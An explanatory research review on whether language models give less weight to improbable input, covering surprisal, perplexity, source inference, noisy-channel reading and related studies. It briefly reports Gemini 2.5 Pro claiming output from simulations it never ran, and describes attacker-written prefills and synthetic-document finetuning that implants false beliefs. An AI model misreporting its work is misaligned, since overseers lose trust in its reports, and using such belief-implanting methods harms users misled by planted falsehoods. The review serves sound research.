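# Do language models discount input text they find improbable?

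## Improbable text and what it would mean to discount it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents that search the web all run on such models. Much of what a model takes in is text it would rarely produce, such as misspelt messages, news about events after its training ended, pages in languages with few speakers, and the output of other programs. The model computes probabilities for this text as it does for any other, and they are low.

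A model that assigns a sentence a low probability may still use it exactly as it would use a probable one. It may also discount the sentence, which means giving it less weight than if it had assigned the same text a higher probability.

### How a model reads

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. At every position, the network scores each token in its vocabulary as a possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with only four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for": "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

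When a language model reads text, it computes next-token probabilities as it does when generating, but it doesn't sample from them. The next token is already there, so anyone with access to the network's output can look up the probability it had just before it appeared. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) point out in *Language Models*, their guide for non-specialists, that in practice this probability is always above zero. Text can therefore be very improbable under a model, but not impossible.

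Surprisal puts the probability on a convenient scale. It is the negative logarithm of a token's probability given everything before it:

surprisal(tᵢ) = −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A token of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one of probability 1/8 has 3 bits, one of probability 1/1024 has 10. Probabilities multiply along a text, so surprisals add. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, N, gives an average that allows comparison between long texts and short ones, and perplexity is two raised to that average:

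perplexity = 2^( (surprisal(t₁) + … + surprisal(t_N)) / N )

Many papers use natural logarithms instead. Surprisal is then measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal, which gives the same number as before. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that surprisal, log probability and perplexity are all transformations of one quantity.

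Perplexity can also be read as a number of choices. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, gives the example of a language with only the words red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in this language. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model, so it makes no sense to ask how improbable a text is without naming the model.

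### One false word, in a short text and in a long one

Suppose the sentence "Paris is in France" has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and replacing "France" with "Peru" lowers the last probability to 1/1024. A second example is the same replacement in a 100-token passage that averaged 1.5 bits per token before the change.

| Text | Total surprisal | Average per token | Perplexity |
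|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits | 1.5 bits | 2.8 |
| "Paris is in Peru" | 1 + 2 + 1 + 10 = 14 bits | 3.5 bits | 11.3 |
| 100-token passage with "France" | 150 bits | 1.5 bits | 2.8 |
| Same passage with "Peru" | 158 bits | 1.58 bits | 3.0 |

The false word has a surprisal of 10 bits in both places. It quadruples the perplexity of the short sentence but barely changes that of the passage. Screening documents by perplexity would therefore reject the four-word sentence and accept the passage, although both contain the same falsehood.

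*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) similarly proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence with very low perplexity that the model fails to predict correctly. High perplexity is also an unreliable sign that something is wrong. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a handful of machine-written continuations. The two with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and one in very simple language, and the one with the highest was a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound. The problem is worst for short sentences, which give the model little context for predicting an unusual word.

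Looking at single tokens helps, but the choice of scale still matters. For one token, perplexity is the inverse of the probability, so changing "France" to "Peru" raises perplexity from 4 to 1024 but surprisal only from 2 to 10 bits. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares sentences that differ by about a word, and uses perplexity because it spikes like this. The choice of unit matters too. Experimenters choose words and phrases, but models assign probabilities to tokens, and the two often don't match. In *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue that a study should state its unit openly and treat the split into tokens as an implementation detail. For the same reason, two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

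### Wording, claim and authorship

"Peru" has a high surprisal because the sentence is false. Plenty of true sentences score just as badly.

"Paris si in France" contains a typing error, and "Parizo estas en Francio" says the same thing in Esperanto. In both, the wording is improbable but the claim is ordinary. Rare languages have a further disadvantage, because token vocabularies are built from frequent letter sequences. A language that is scarce in the data gets few tokens of its own, and as Serrano and colleagues explain, its words are split into many small pieces. Still, how odd a text's wording is seems only loosely related to how hard the text is to use. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) filled the formulas of a set of logic problems with nonsense words, such as "balaring a montery". Perplexity rose from about 10 to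 about 30, but across the problems it did not reliably predict whether models solved them.

A fluent sentence can make an improbable claim. Serrano and colleagues give the example of one that falsely dates the signing of the Declaration of Independence to 1501. *Shades of Zero* (2025) studies this kind of improbability by measuring the surprisal of sentence endings that describe probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. It averages surprisal over the tokens in each ending, since an ending with more tokens would otherwise look less probable just because it is longer.

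Still, the probability of a sentence is a poor estimate of the probability of what it describes. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes the two. Many strings can describe the same event, so the event's probability is the sum of theirs, and each string's share depends on how people tend to phrase things. People also write selectively, so a true statement can have high surprisal because it is too obvious to write down. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

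The least familiar kind of improbability concerns authorship, or whether the model would have written the text itself. Suppose a user asks where Paris is, and the model nearly always answers with two polite sentences that mention the Seine. The bare reply "Paris is in France" is true and well formed, but this model would almost never give it at this point. Researchers call such text *off-policy*, and text that the model could plausibly have produced there *on-policy*. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, uses them for training data. On-policy learning updates a model on samples from its own current distribution, and off-policy learning updates it on text from elsewhere. The same distinction applies to text that a model only reads. Text written by a person is on-policy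 if it matches what the model would have written.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of a model's predictions, which is the average surprisal of the next token if that token is drawn from the model's own distribution. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, read its own chat answers, the median entropy was 0.02 nats. On ordinary web text it was 1.74. The first value means the model had practically one option for the next token, and the second is equivalent to five or six equally likely options. The comparison is crude, because the chat answers came in chat formatting and the web text did not. In a fairer test, five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, all in the same format. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, even though different models' replies can sound much alike to a person.

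These kinds of improbable text overlap. A message full of typing errors is also off-policy for a chatbot that never makes them, and a strange claim is often strangely worded. An experiment that reports a single perplexity per document can't separate these kinds.

### Whose probabilities?

The model's own distribution changes with its training. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the textbook, describes three stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good responses. Finally, preference alignment trains it to give responses that people prefer. "Further training" means all training after pretraining.

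Further training narrows a model's distribution over next tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and further-trained Llama models by the effective number of plausible next tokens. Further training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as a factor of ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. An opening that was one of a dozen plausible ones for the base model can therefore be very improbable for the further-trained model.

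It also moves the distribution somewhere else. In the idealised account that Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) use in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, training on preferences turns the base probability p(y) of a text y into a new probability q(y):

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Here r(y) is the reward, a number for how much people like the text, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z keeps the probabilities summing to 1. A text that is improbable under p can be probable under q if its reward is high enough. Tan and colleagues prove that in large samples from the trained model, average reward and average log probability under the base model trade off against each other. Perplexity measured with a base model, a common shortcut, can therefore be quite misleading about what the chat version would have said.

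Wagner and Abend add that the two distributions describe different things. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a base model completing "the coin landed on" estimates how often writers put "heads" there, which may be more than 60 percent because writers favour the word. A model trained to give the best single answer should say "heads" every time, so its probability for "tails" should fall towards zero, even though the coin lands tails 40 percent of the time. High surprisal in a chat model may therefore mean only that some other answer was better.

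The context is everything the model has in front of it: instructions from the developer, the user's messages, documents, results from tools, and the model's own earlier output. Role tags in the text mark who each part comes from. All the probabilities above are conditional on this context and can shift within a few lines. If a document has already said that Paris is in Peru, the second "Peru" takes far fewer bits to encode than the first. A document can therefore make its own claims more probable by repeating them. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined tokens that models predicted well although the preceding context had hardly ever occurred in training. In 61 percent of these cases, the token completed a two-token sequence that had appeared earlier in the same text, compared with 11.2 percent in the rest of the material.

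Whether text counts as a model's own depends on both training and context. G. and Lindsey found that the base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on the chat version's answers as on other models' answers, so the entropy gap between own and foreign text came from further training. A developer or an attacker can also write a *prefill*, which is text placed in the model's own turn under its role tag. The tag then marks the words as the model's, although the model might never have written them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect this mismatch.

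### Models underrate rare text

Suppose one knew exactly which model and which context were meant. The probabilities would still be off, and off in a particular direction.

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made a language for which they could compute it. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Then they trained new networks on a million sequences from this source and compared the probabilities that these networks assigned to 500,000 new sequences with the true ones. The new networks underestimated the probabilities of sequences from the language, and the underestimates were larger for rarer sequences.

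The missing probability had gone to malformed sequences. When LeBrun and colleagues scrambled sequences by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, the networks soon overestimated the probability of the results. Over the course of 30 million training sequences, the error shrank and then levelled off.

These networks are small by present standards, and an artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one, so the size of the error is a poor guide to current models. The cause seems more likely to persist, because language has many expressions that are individually rare but common as a group. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), a larger training set always brings in new rare items that the model sees only once, which is why extra data reduces problems of this kind slowly. A model will therefore tend to assign too low a probability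 to a rare dialect word or an unusual but correct sentence, and too high a probability to scrambled text. If models do give less weight to improbable input, they will discount legitimate rare text more than its true probability warrants.

### Five ways to discount a sentence

A model given a document that contains the sentence "Paris is in Peru" could discount that sentence in several largely unrelated ways.

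- *Misreading.* The model processes the sentence as something more usual. Asked what the document says, it answers "France".
- *Disbelieving.* The model can report that the document says "Peru", but when the user asks where Paris is, it gives its prior answer, the one it gives with no document at all. The opposite behaviour, answering as the document says, is context-following.
- *Taking for fiction, error or a test.* The model treats the sentence as part of a story, as a slip, or as something an examiner planted, and responds to that instead of to the statement.
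- *Rating lower.* A model that grades or ranks texts gives the improbable one a lower score than an equally good text with a higher probability. Self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output when judging, may be a case of this.
- *Disowning.* The sentence stands in the model's own turn as a prefill. The model says that it did not write it, which is detection, or steers away from where it leads, which is resistance. Either can happen without the other.

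These need separate tests because a result on one is weak evidence about the others. A model might copy a bizarre sentence exactly and then ignore it. It might also follow a document faithfully but give it a low score when acting as a judge.

Settling any of these questions requires presenting the same content at a higher and a lower probability and measuring how its influence on the model changes. This is fairly easy for wording, since a typing error can raise a sentence's surprisal without changing its meaning. For authorship, two models can each read their own text and the other's, so that every text is on-policy for one model and off-policy for the other. Claims are harder to test because changing "France" to "Peru" alters what the sentence says as well as its probability, and a model that rejects "Peru" may do so because it has learned a lot about where Paris is. Experimenters can at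 least alter facts by degrees, as the ClashEval benchmark does, and check whether the model follows the context less often as the altered fact becomes less probable.

Influence needs a measure too. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) proposes a persuasion score, which captures how far a context c shifts the distribution over answers a to a question q:

score = Σₐ P(a | c, q) · log( P(a | c, q) / P(a | q) )

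The score is zero if the context changes nothing, but its maximum depends on how probable the document's answer was beforehand. If the model puts all its probability on that answer, the sum reduces to −log P(a | q), the answer's surprisal without the document. In the Paris example, a document that says "France" can score at most 2 bits and one that says "Peru" can score up to 10. An improbable document may therefore get the higher score even if the model discounts it. A "Peru" document with only half its possible effect would still score 5 bits, more than twice the maximum for the "France" document. A fair comparison has to use the share of cases in which the model follows the document, or measure each score relative to its maximum.

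## What predicting the next word implies about improbable text

One might think that discounting needs no experiment, because it seems to follow from how language models are made. The argument is short:

1. Training rewards a model for probable continuations.
2. The model therefore treats probability as a mark of correctness.
3. So it gives improbable input less weight.

Loosely read, each step sounds right. The trouble starts with what training actually computes.

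### What the training loss scores

In pretraining, the network processes a passage, and the software adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to reduce a loss. The loss is the passage's total surprisal, the sum of −log P(token | everything before it) over its tokens. Lowering it means giving higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next, whatever they were. If the passage contains "Paris is in Peru", raising the probability of "Peru" lowers the loss. Wagner and Abend describe the ideal outcome as a model that completely recovers the distribution the data came from. Such a model gives rare continuations low probabilities because they are rare, and its loss would rise if it made them lower. The first premise should therefore be that training rewards accurate probabilities, including low ones.

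Further training comes closer to the premise as worded, since preference alignment does raise the probability of answers that people like. But it applies to what the model writes. Similarly, only the response adds to the loss in Wagner and Abend's formula for instruction tuning, so the improbability of the user's message doesn't add to it.

The second premise is wrong about what the probabilities measure. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers the question of whether the earth is flat or round in proportion to what people believe, with "round" 80 percent of the time, "flat" 10 percent and "unsure" 10 percent. This could be a perfect estimate of what people say, yet one answer in ten would be a confident falsehood. A chat model's probabilities come closer to marking the best answer, as with the coin that it should always call heads, but only for the model's own reply, not for text that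 somebody else supplied. True statements are probably more predictable than false ones on average, at least in careful writing, so a model could learn to use improbability as one clue to error, but it would take experiments to find out whether it does.

Even if it does, step 3 wouldn't follow from the training objective. In "Paris is in Peru", the token "Peru" adds 10 bits to the loss when the network predicts it. After that, "Peru" is part of the context for every later prediction, and the later terms of the loss measure only how well the network uses it to predict the rest, regardless of how improbable it was.

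Predicting the next word well often requires giving an improbable token a lot of weight. Suppose a news report quotes a witness with a rare surname, and the network's loss on the surname is 30 bits when it first appears. The report will probably name the witness again. A network that gave the surname less weight because it was rare would incur many of those bits of loss again, and training would correct it. Typing errors have the opposite effect. A writer who types "Paris si in France" carries on as if the sentence said "is", so the network predicts best if it treats "si" as the intended word. Researchers call this noisy-channel inference. Training favours whichever treatment worked on similar passages in the training data, and the loss contains no general penalty for improbable input.

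### Inference about the source

If prediction alone doesn't imply discounting, what does it imply? Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that the sentences of a document hang together. A biography goes on being a biography. To predict its next token well, a model has to infer from the text so far what kind of document it is reading, which they call the latent concept. If we write s for the source of the text instead, the prediction is an average over possible sources:

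P(next | text) = Σₛ P(next | text, s) · P(s | text)

P(s | text) ∝ P(text | s) · P(s)

The second line is Bayes' rule. A source is more probable given the text if it was probable beforehand, P(s), and if it was likely to produce this text, P(text | s).

Suppose a text comes either from a careful writer, with a prior probability of 0.95, or from one who makes things up, with a prior probability of 0.05. The next sentence is one that the careful writer would produce with probability 0.000001 and the other writer with probability 0.001.

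- Careful writer: 0.95 × 0.000001 = 0.00000095
- Fabulist: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

The fabulist's share of the total is 0.00005 / 0.00005095, or 98 percent. If the fabulist follows such a sentence with another marvel 60 percent of the time, and the careful writer does so 1 percent of the time, then the improbable sentence raises the probability that a marvel comes next from 4 percent to 59 percent.

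Whether the model should believe the sentence is a separate question. Given the sentence "A dragon lives under the Seine," the model should expect the dragon to appear again later in the text, but should leave it out of advice to a tourist. The model would then be discounting the sentence because its source is unreliable, not because the sentence is improbable. Suppose the fabulist were instead a correspondent who reports strange but real events, with all the numbers unchanged. The text would then be 98 percent likely to come from the correspondent, and the model should believe the same improbable sentence.

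How strongly a sentence indicates which writer produced it depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two writers, not on its surprisal. The original sentence has a surprisal of about 14 bits under the mixture of the two. A sentence with a probability of 0.000001 under both would have a surprisal of about 20 bits, but would leave the probability that the fabulist wrote it at 5 percent.

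Xie and colleagues developed their account to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Such a prompt is improbable text, because biographies go from a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, the prompt still works if each example provides more information about the concept than is lost at the unnatural join after it. Each further example then multiplies the odds against the wrong concepts, and as the number of examples grows, the model's predictions approach the best possible. The proof requires the joins to be about equally improbable under every concept, so that their improbability nearly cancels out when concepts are compared.

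They also trained small networks on about 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when all the training documents came from a single concept, so the networks seem to have needed practice at telling concepts apart. Improbable input did cause trouble in two cases. In some settings, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, perhaps because the prompt's unfamiliar format interfered, though accuracy could recover with more examples. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training set. A model can only choose among sources it has learned something about, so it may attribute text from a new kind of source to the wrong one.

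Incidental details can be clues to a text's source. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an essay on an online forum, points out that a base model draws inferences from the layout of a document's header and from what the header leaves out. If most training texts with a named author are academic papers, adding an author's name to a prompt could make the continuation academic, whoever the author is. The essay also argues that chat training makes this inference less clear. When a chatbot writes a news article from 2030, nobody can tell whether it is extrapolating from news, borrowing from science fiction or producing what sounds helpful.

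### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits its training distribution exactly, which no real model does. The errors could matter for rare text in particular, because LeBrun and colleagues found with their artificial language that networks underestimate the probability of rare sequences. If the careful writer's true probability for the strange sentence were 0.00001 and the model's estimate were ten times too low, the model would put the probability of the fabulist at 98 percent when it should be 84 percent. Errors like this would lead a model to treat honest sources as unreliable too often.

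Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) raise a more direct objection in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have for data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6. If a simulated toss is drawn from that prediction and added to the data, the model's next prediction may go up or down, but it must stay at 0.6 on average, because the simulated toss adds no new information about the coin. In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found violations of this property, and uncertainty that did not shrink with more data as it does in Bayesian learning. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

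Some recent papers still defend the Bayesian account. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis in which uncertainty about the task in the prompt limits how well a model can do. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends inference over latent concepts from toy problems to large models. These results are compatible with the violations if "Bayesian" means roughly right on average rather than exactly right each time.

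*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can match an ideal observer only roughly. The researchers gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a biased coin, either as a full record of tosses or as a summary of the counts. They then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. From this they worked out how firmly the model had held its earlier estimate, expressed as a number of tosses. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses count as 64 in either form. For the models, they counted as between 20 and 53 when given as a record and between 9 and 151 when given as a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64 than smaller ones.

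The layout of the text changed how much the same tosses affected the models' predictions. Three models were suitable for a test in which 16 new tosses either began a new line or continued the line of the old record. When the tosses continued the old line, they had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's next-toss prediction and little effect on the other two models' predictions. So models can give input less weight for reasons unrelated to its plausibility.

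One version of the experiment comes close to the fabulist example. The prompt reported a source's claim about the coin and stated that the source had been right in either 95 or 55 percent of earlier cases. An ideal observer would discount the claim according to this record and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models that Li and colleagues ran on their own machines, only Qwen3-32B did both.

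Writing out the reasoning largely corrected the weights. When three of the models wrote a chain of thought that counted the tosses, 64 observations were worth 58 to 67 in either form. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast in a harder task. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt, and had models identify a protein from up to six experiments. Without a chain of thought, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points below an exact Bayesian reasoner's. With one, recent open models came close to the exact answer. In a version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro at first reported output from simulations it had never run, but matched the exact reasoner's performance once it could execute code.

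These tests either give the model the probabilities or let it estimate them by counting. Web pages don't come with figures for how often people who make things up write such sentences, so a model that applies Bayes' rule correctly to given numbers may still misjudge a source. But the argument doesn't require exact updating. It requires only that models use text as evidence about what comes next, and that the weight they give it depends on more than its probability.

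### Training on surprising text

Surprise has a much more direct effect during training than when the model reads with its weights fixed. At each position, the update pushes up the network's score for the token that occurred, with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with p = 0.99 gives a push of 0.01, one with p = 0.5 gives 0.5, and one with p = 0.001 gives 0.999. The push can't exceed 1, so a one-in-a-million token counts barely more than a one-in-a-thousand token, but both count far more than a predictable one. The optimiser and the rest of the network also affect how the weights change, but surprising text tends to produce a larger update, which is the opposite of discounting.

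In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues measured what such updates do. They assembled 1,320 short texts that ranged from plain facts to scrambled words, each with one of 12 keywords. One text, a fanciful passage about hurricanes, ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. They inserted each text separately into the training of a language model and then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". A model that had learned the hurricane text might answer that the water can be vermilion. They call this spill-over priming, and measure it as the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over the openings.

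Of the eight properties measured before training, the probability of the keyword in its text was the most reliable predictor of priming. Priming occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, with very little above that threshold. This held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. Three presentations of a text, one every 20 training steps, were enough to produce the pattern.

To check that low probability was a cause of the priming, they rewrote the 48 texts with the most priming so that intermediate steps led up to the surprising keyword. This made the keyword far more probable while keeping the content much the same. Median priming fell by 75 percent in PaLM 2 and by about 50 percent in the Gemma and Llama models, while the models still learned the original text. A test of discounting needs this kind of comparison, and here the less probable version had more influence.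 The reason is unclear. Priming may be a by-product of the extra memorising that a surprising text requires, but the two rose together during training only in PaLM 2, not in Llama or Gemma.

Sun and colleagues also put the same texts in a prompt, without training the models on them. The link between low probability and priming was then much weaker, although it remained visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". Results about training on surprising text therefore don't apply to reading it. The weaker link also doesn't mean that the models discounted the surprising texts when reading them. Priming is a mistake, since the hurricane passage is no reason to expect vermilion water, and a model can use a passage fully without making that mistake.

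### Can training make a model believe an implausible fact?

Priming concerns the probability of a word, but a model that believes a claim should also use it in related tasks and stick to it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false facts of varying plausibility. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted, and the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, a method called synthetic document finetuning.

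The training worked well for facts that were merely false. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F used that temperature in code for a smart oven and in estimates of what bakeries spend on maintenance. The model mostly kept such beliefs when it was told to distrust the training and when it debated a second model. When the researchers only asserted the facts in a prompt, the model also used them in related tasks, but it often gave them up under the same pressure.

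Facts that contradict basic knowledge were harder to establish. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. More documents helped with such facts. For more plausible facts, 10,000 documents, or about 5 million tokens, gave high rates of belief on simple questions. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before this training explained nearly 60 percent of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's own plausibility ratings explained less.

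Low probability went with more influence in Sun and colleagues' study and with less in this one, but the two studies measure different things. A network can reduce its loss on documents about inverse cube gravity by changing what it predicts about gravity everywhere, or by changing what it predicts only in documents of this kind. The second solution may be more likely the more a fact conflicts with the network's other predictions. The gravity model's split behaviour fits this explanation, although the study doesn't establish it.

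Slocum and colleagues rewrote the synthetic documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the model's belief hardly changed. If source inference worked the same way in training, one would also expect documents from reputable sources to have more effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests. However, all the documents about a fact agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between a reputable source and a dubious one.

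Training can also change how much weight a model gives to its input text. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. The tag predicts the rest of the document well, however implausible the fact, so relying on it lowers the loss. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them as its own knowledge, without citing the prompt. The rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

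Part of this increase came from the model mentioning the source of the fact less often. In a smaller run, the original model acted on the stated fact in 30 percent of its responses, but in only 8 percent did it act on the fact without mentioning the source. Even so, after training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, the model acted on new facts in 57 percent of responses, whether or not it cited the prompt. It still did worse on blatantly false facts, especially when a user objected. Sutradhar and Roger tested models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and warn that it could be harder to get more capable models to accept a stated fact, because they have more knowledge and are more likely to detect a conflict.

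## Misreading unusual input as something more usual

A model that misreads "Peru" as "France" responds to a more probable text than the one it was given. Sometimes the user wants this, as when the model reads "Paris si in France" as "Paris is in France".

### Reading through noise

People do this too, and Levy (2008) and Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) developed noisy-channel inference as an account of how they read. Readers allow for the possibility that a slip, background noise or a lapse of attention has changed a sentence on its way to them, and they work out what the writer probably meant. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* gives the rule, which in words is:

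P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) · P(seen | intended)

Bayes' rule applies here too, with intended sentences in place of possible sources. The first factor is the probability that someone would want to say the sentence. The second is the probability that the sentence, if intended, would reach the reader in the form they see.

Read literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle receives the daughter. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) explains that the alternative "gave the candle to the daughter" has a high prior because people often hand things to each other, and that dropping a short word is a common error. Suppose the numbers are as follows.

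- Literal reading: 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.00000099
- Corrected reading: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The literal message is a thousand times less probable than the corrected one, but the corrected one requires an error that happens once in a thousand sentences, so the two readings are about equally probable. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is just as strange, but here the writer would have had to add a "to" by mistake. If that is ten times rarer than dropping one, the corrected reading has a probability of only about 9 percent. Gibson and colleagues found that people correct sentences with a missing "to" more often than sentences with an extra one.

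As with the careful writer and the fabulist, only the comparison between the candidates matters. A reader should take a strange sentence literally, however high its surprisal, if no similar sentence is more likely. Correction is also reasonable only if errors are as common as the reader supposes, and it can do harm in a task that requires exact reading.

### Implausible sentences

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, on sentences like these, with questions such as whether the daughter received something. ChatGPT gave the corrected reading for 92 percent of implausible sentences of the "gave the candle the daughter" type, and for 74 percent of implausible sentences of both types combined. So ChatGPT, like people, corrected more often where the error was more likely, while Vicuna did not show this sensitivity to structure.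 A general tendency to say yes could have inflated the percentages, because "yes" is the corrected answer in the candle example, but it could not explain the difference between the two types.

Models that usually read such sentences literally can misread them when given a second task. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and asked whether the bartender blended the cocktail. In one condition, pieces of addition problems alternated with the words, and the model had to solve the problems as well as answer the question. In a control condition, the same numbers appeared but the model could ignore them.

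Having to do the sums lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible sentences in four of the six constructions tested. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same pattern, but their accuracy stayed close to 100 percent. For the other four models, the clutter alone lowered accuracy, and having to do the sums made no clear further difference. GPT-4o's errors clustered in constructions where the content words alone, such as "bartender", "blend" and "cocktail", suggest an ordinary event. It had answered the same items correctly without the sums, so it could read them. When it also had to do the sums, it seems to have relied on the content words and lost track of "was" and "by".

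The experiment probably understates the problem. The prompt included a worked example in which a refrigerator paints a carpenter, which showed the models that strange sentences should be read literally. Emura and Sugawara also had to drop the candle type from the analysis, because no model met their 80 percent accuracy threshold on it even without sums. However, errors were more frequent when the right answer was "no", so some may reflect a tendency to agree.

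*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes a long dispute about why people answer questions about an odd sentence as if it had been corrected. Some researchers hold that readers map the words to the wrong meaning, and others that readers build the right meaning but go wrong later, when they answer the question. Some evidence hints that language models can register an oddity that people miss. Many people accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to say what it means, but *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) cites evidence that the probabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 do not show this illusion. However, a low probability at the odd word doesn't guarantee that the oddity will affect the model's answer.

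### Improbable answers and improbable inputs

The best-known evidence that probability distorts what models do with text comes from older models. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave five models simple mechanical tasks. One was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable sequence of scrambled words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

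A coded message decodes to only one sentence, so the probability of that sentence should not affect the answer. McCoy and colleagues explain why it does with the same rule as noisy-channel inference. A network's estimate of how well each candidate fits the code is imperfect, so several candidates remain possible and their prior probabilities help to decide between them. Suppose the network rates the fit of "chanted" at 0.6 and that of "changed" at 0.02, but "changed" is 100 times more probable in the sentence. The network will then favor "changed" by more than three to one. GPT-4 made this error when it decoded a sentence about names being "chanted for security reasons" as one about names being changed. On messages in which McCoy and colleagues had replaced one word with an unlikely but grammatical one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more probable original sentence more often than the correct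 one.

The surrounding prompt also affected which words were likely. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the preprint of the same study, reports that some decoded messages contained the word "decryption" when the true message did not, apparently because the instructions were about ciphers.

These experiments varied the probability of the correct output. The input was a coded message, which looks like gibberish whether the sentence behind it is ordinary or bizarre, so the results don't show a general weakness with improbable input. McCoy and colleagues tested input probability separately by having models encode ordinary and bizarre sentences. GPT-4's accuracy was 21 percent on probable sentences and 11 percent on improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. In most of the other tasks, input probability had little or no effect. The exception was giving the birthdays of public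 figures, where accuracy was much lower for rare names, but a model can't work out a birthday from a name and must have learned it in training.

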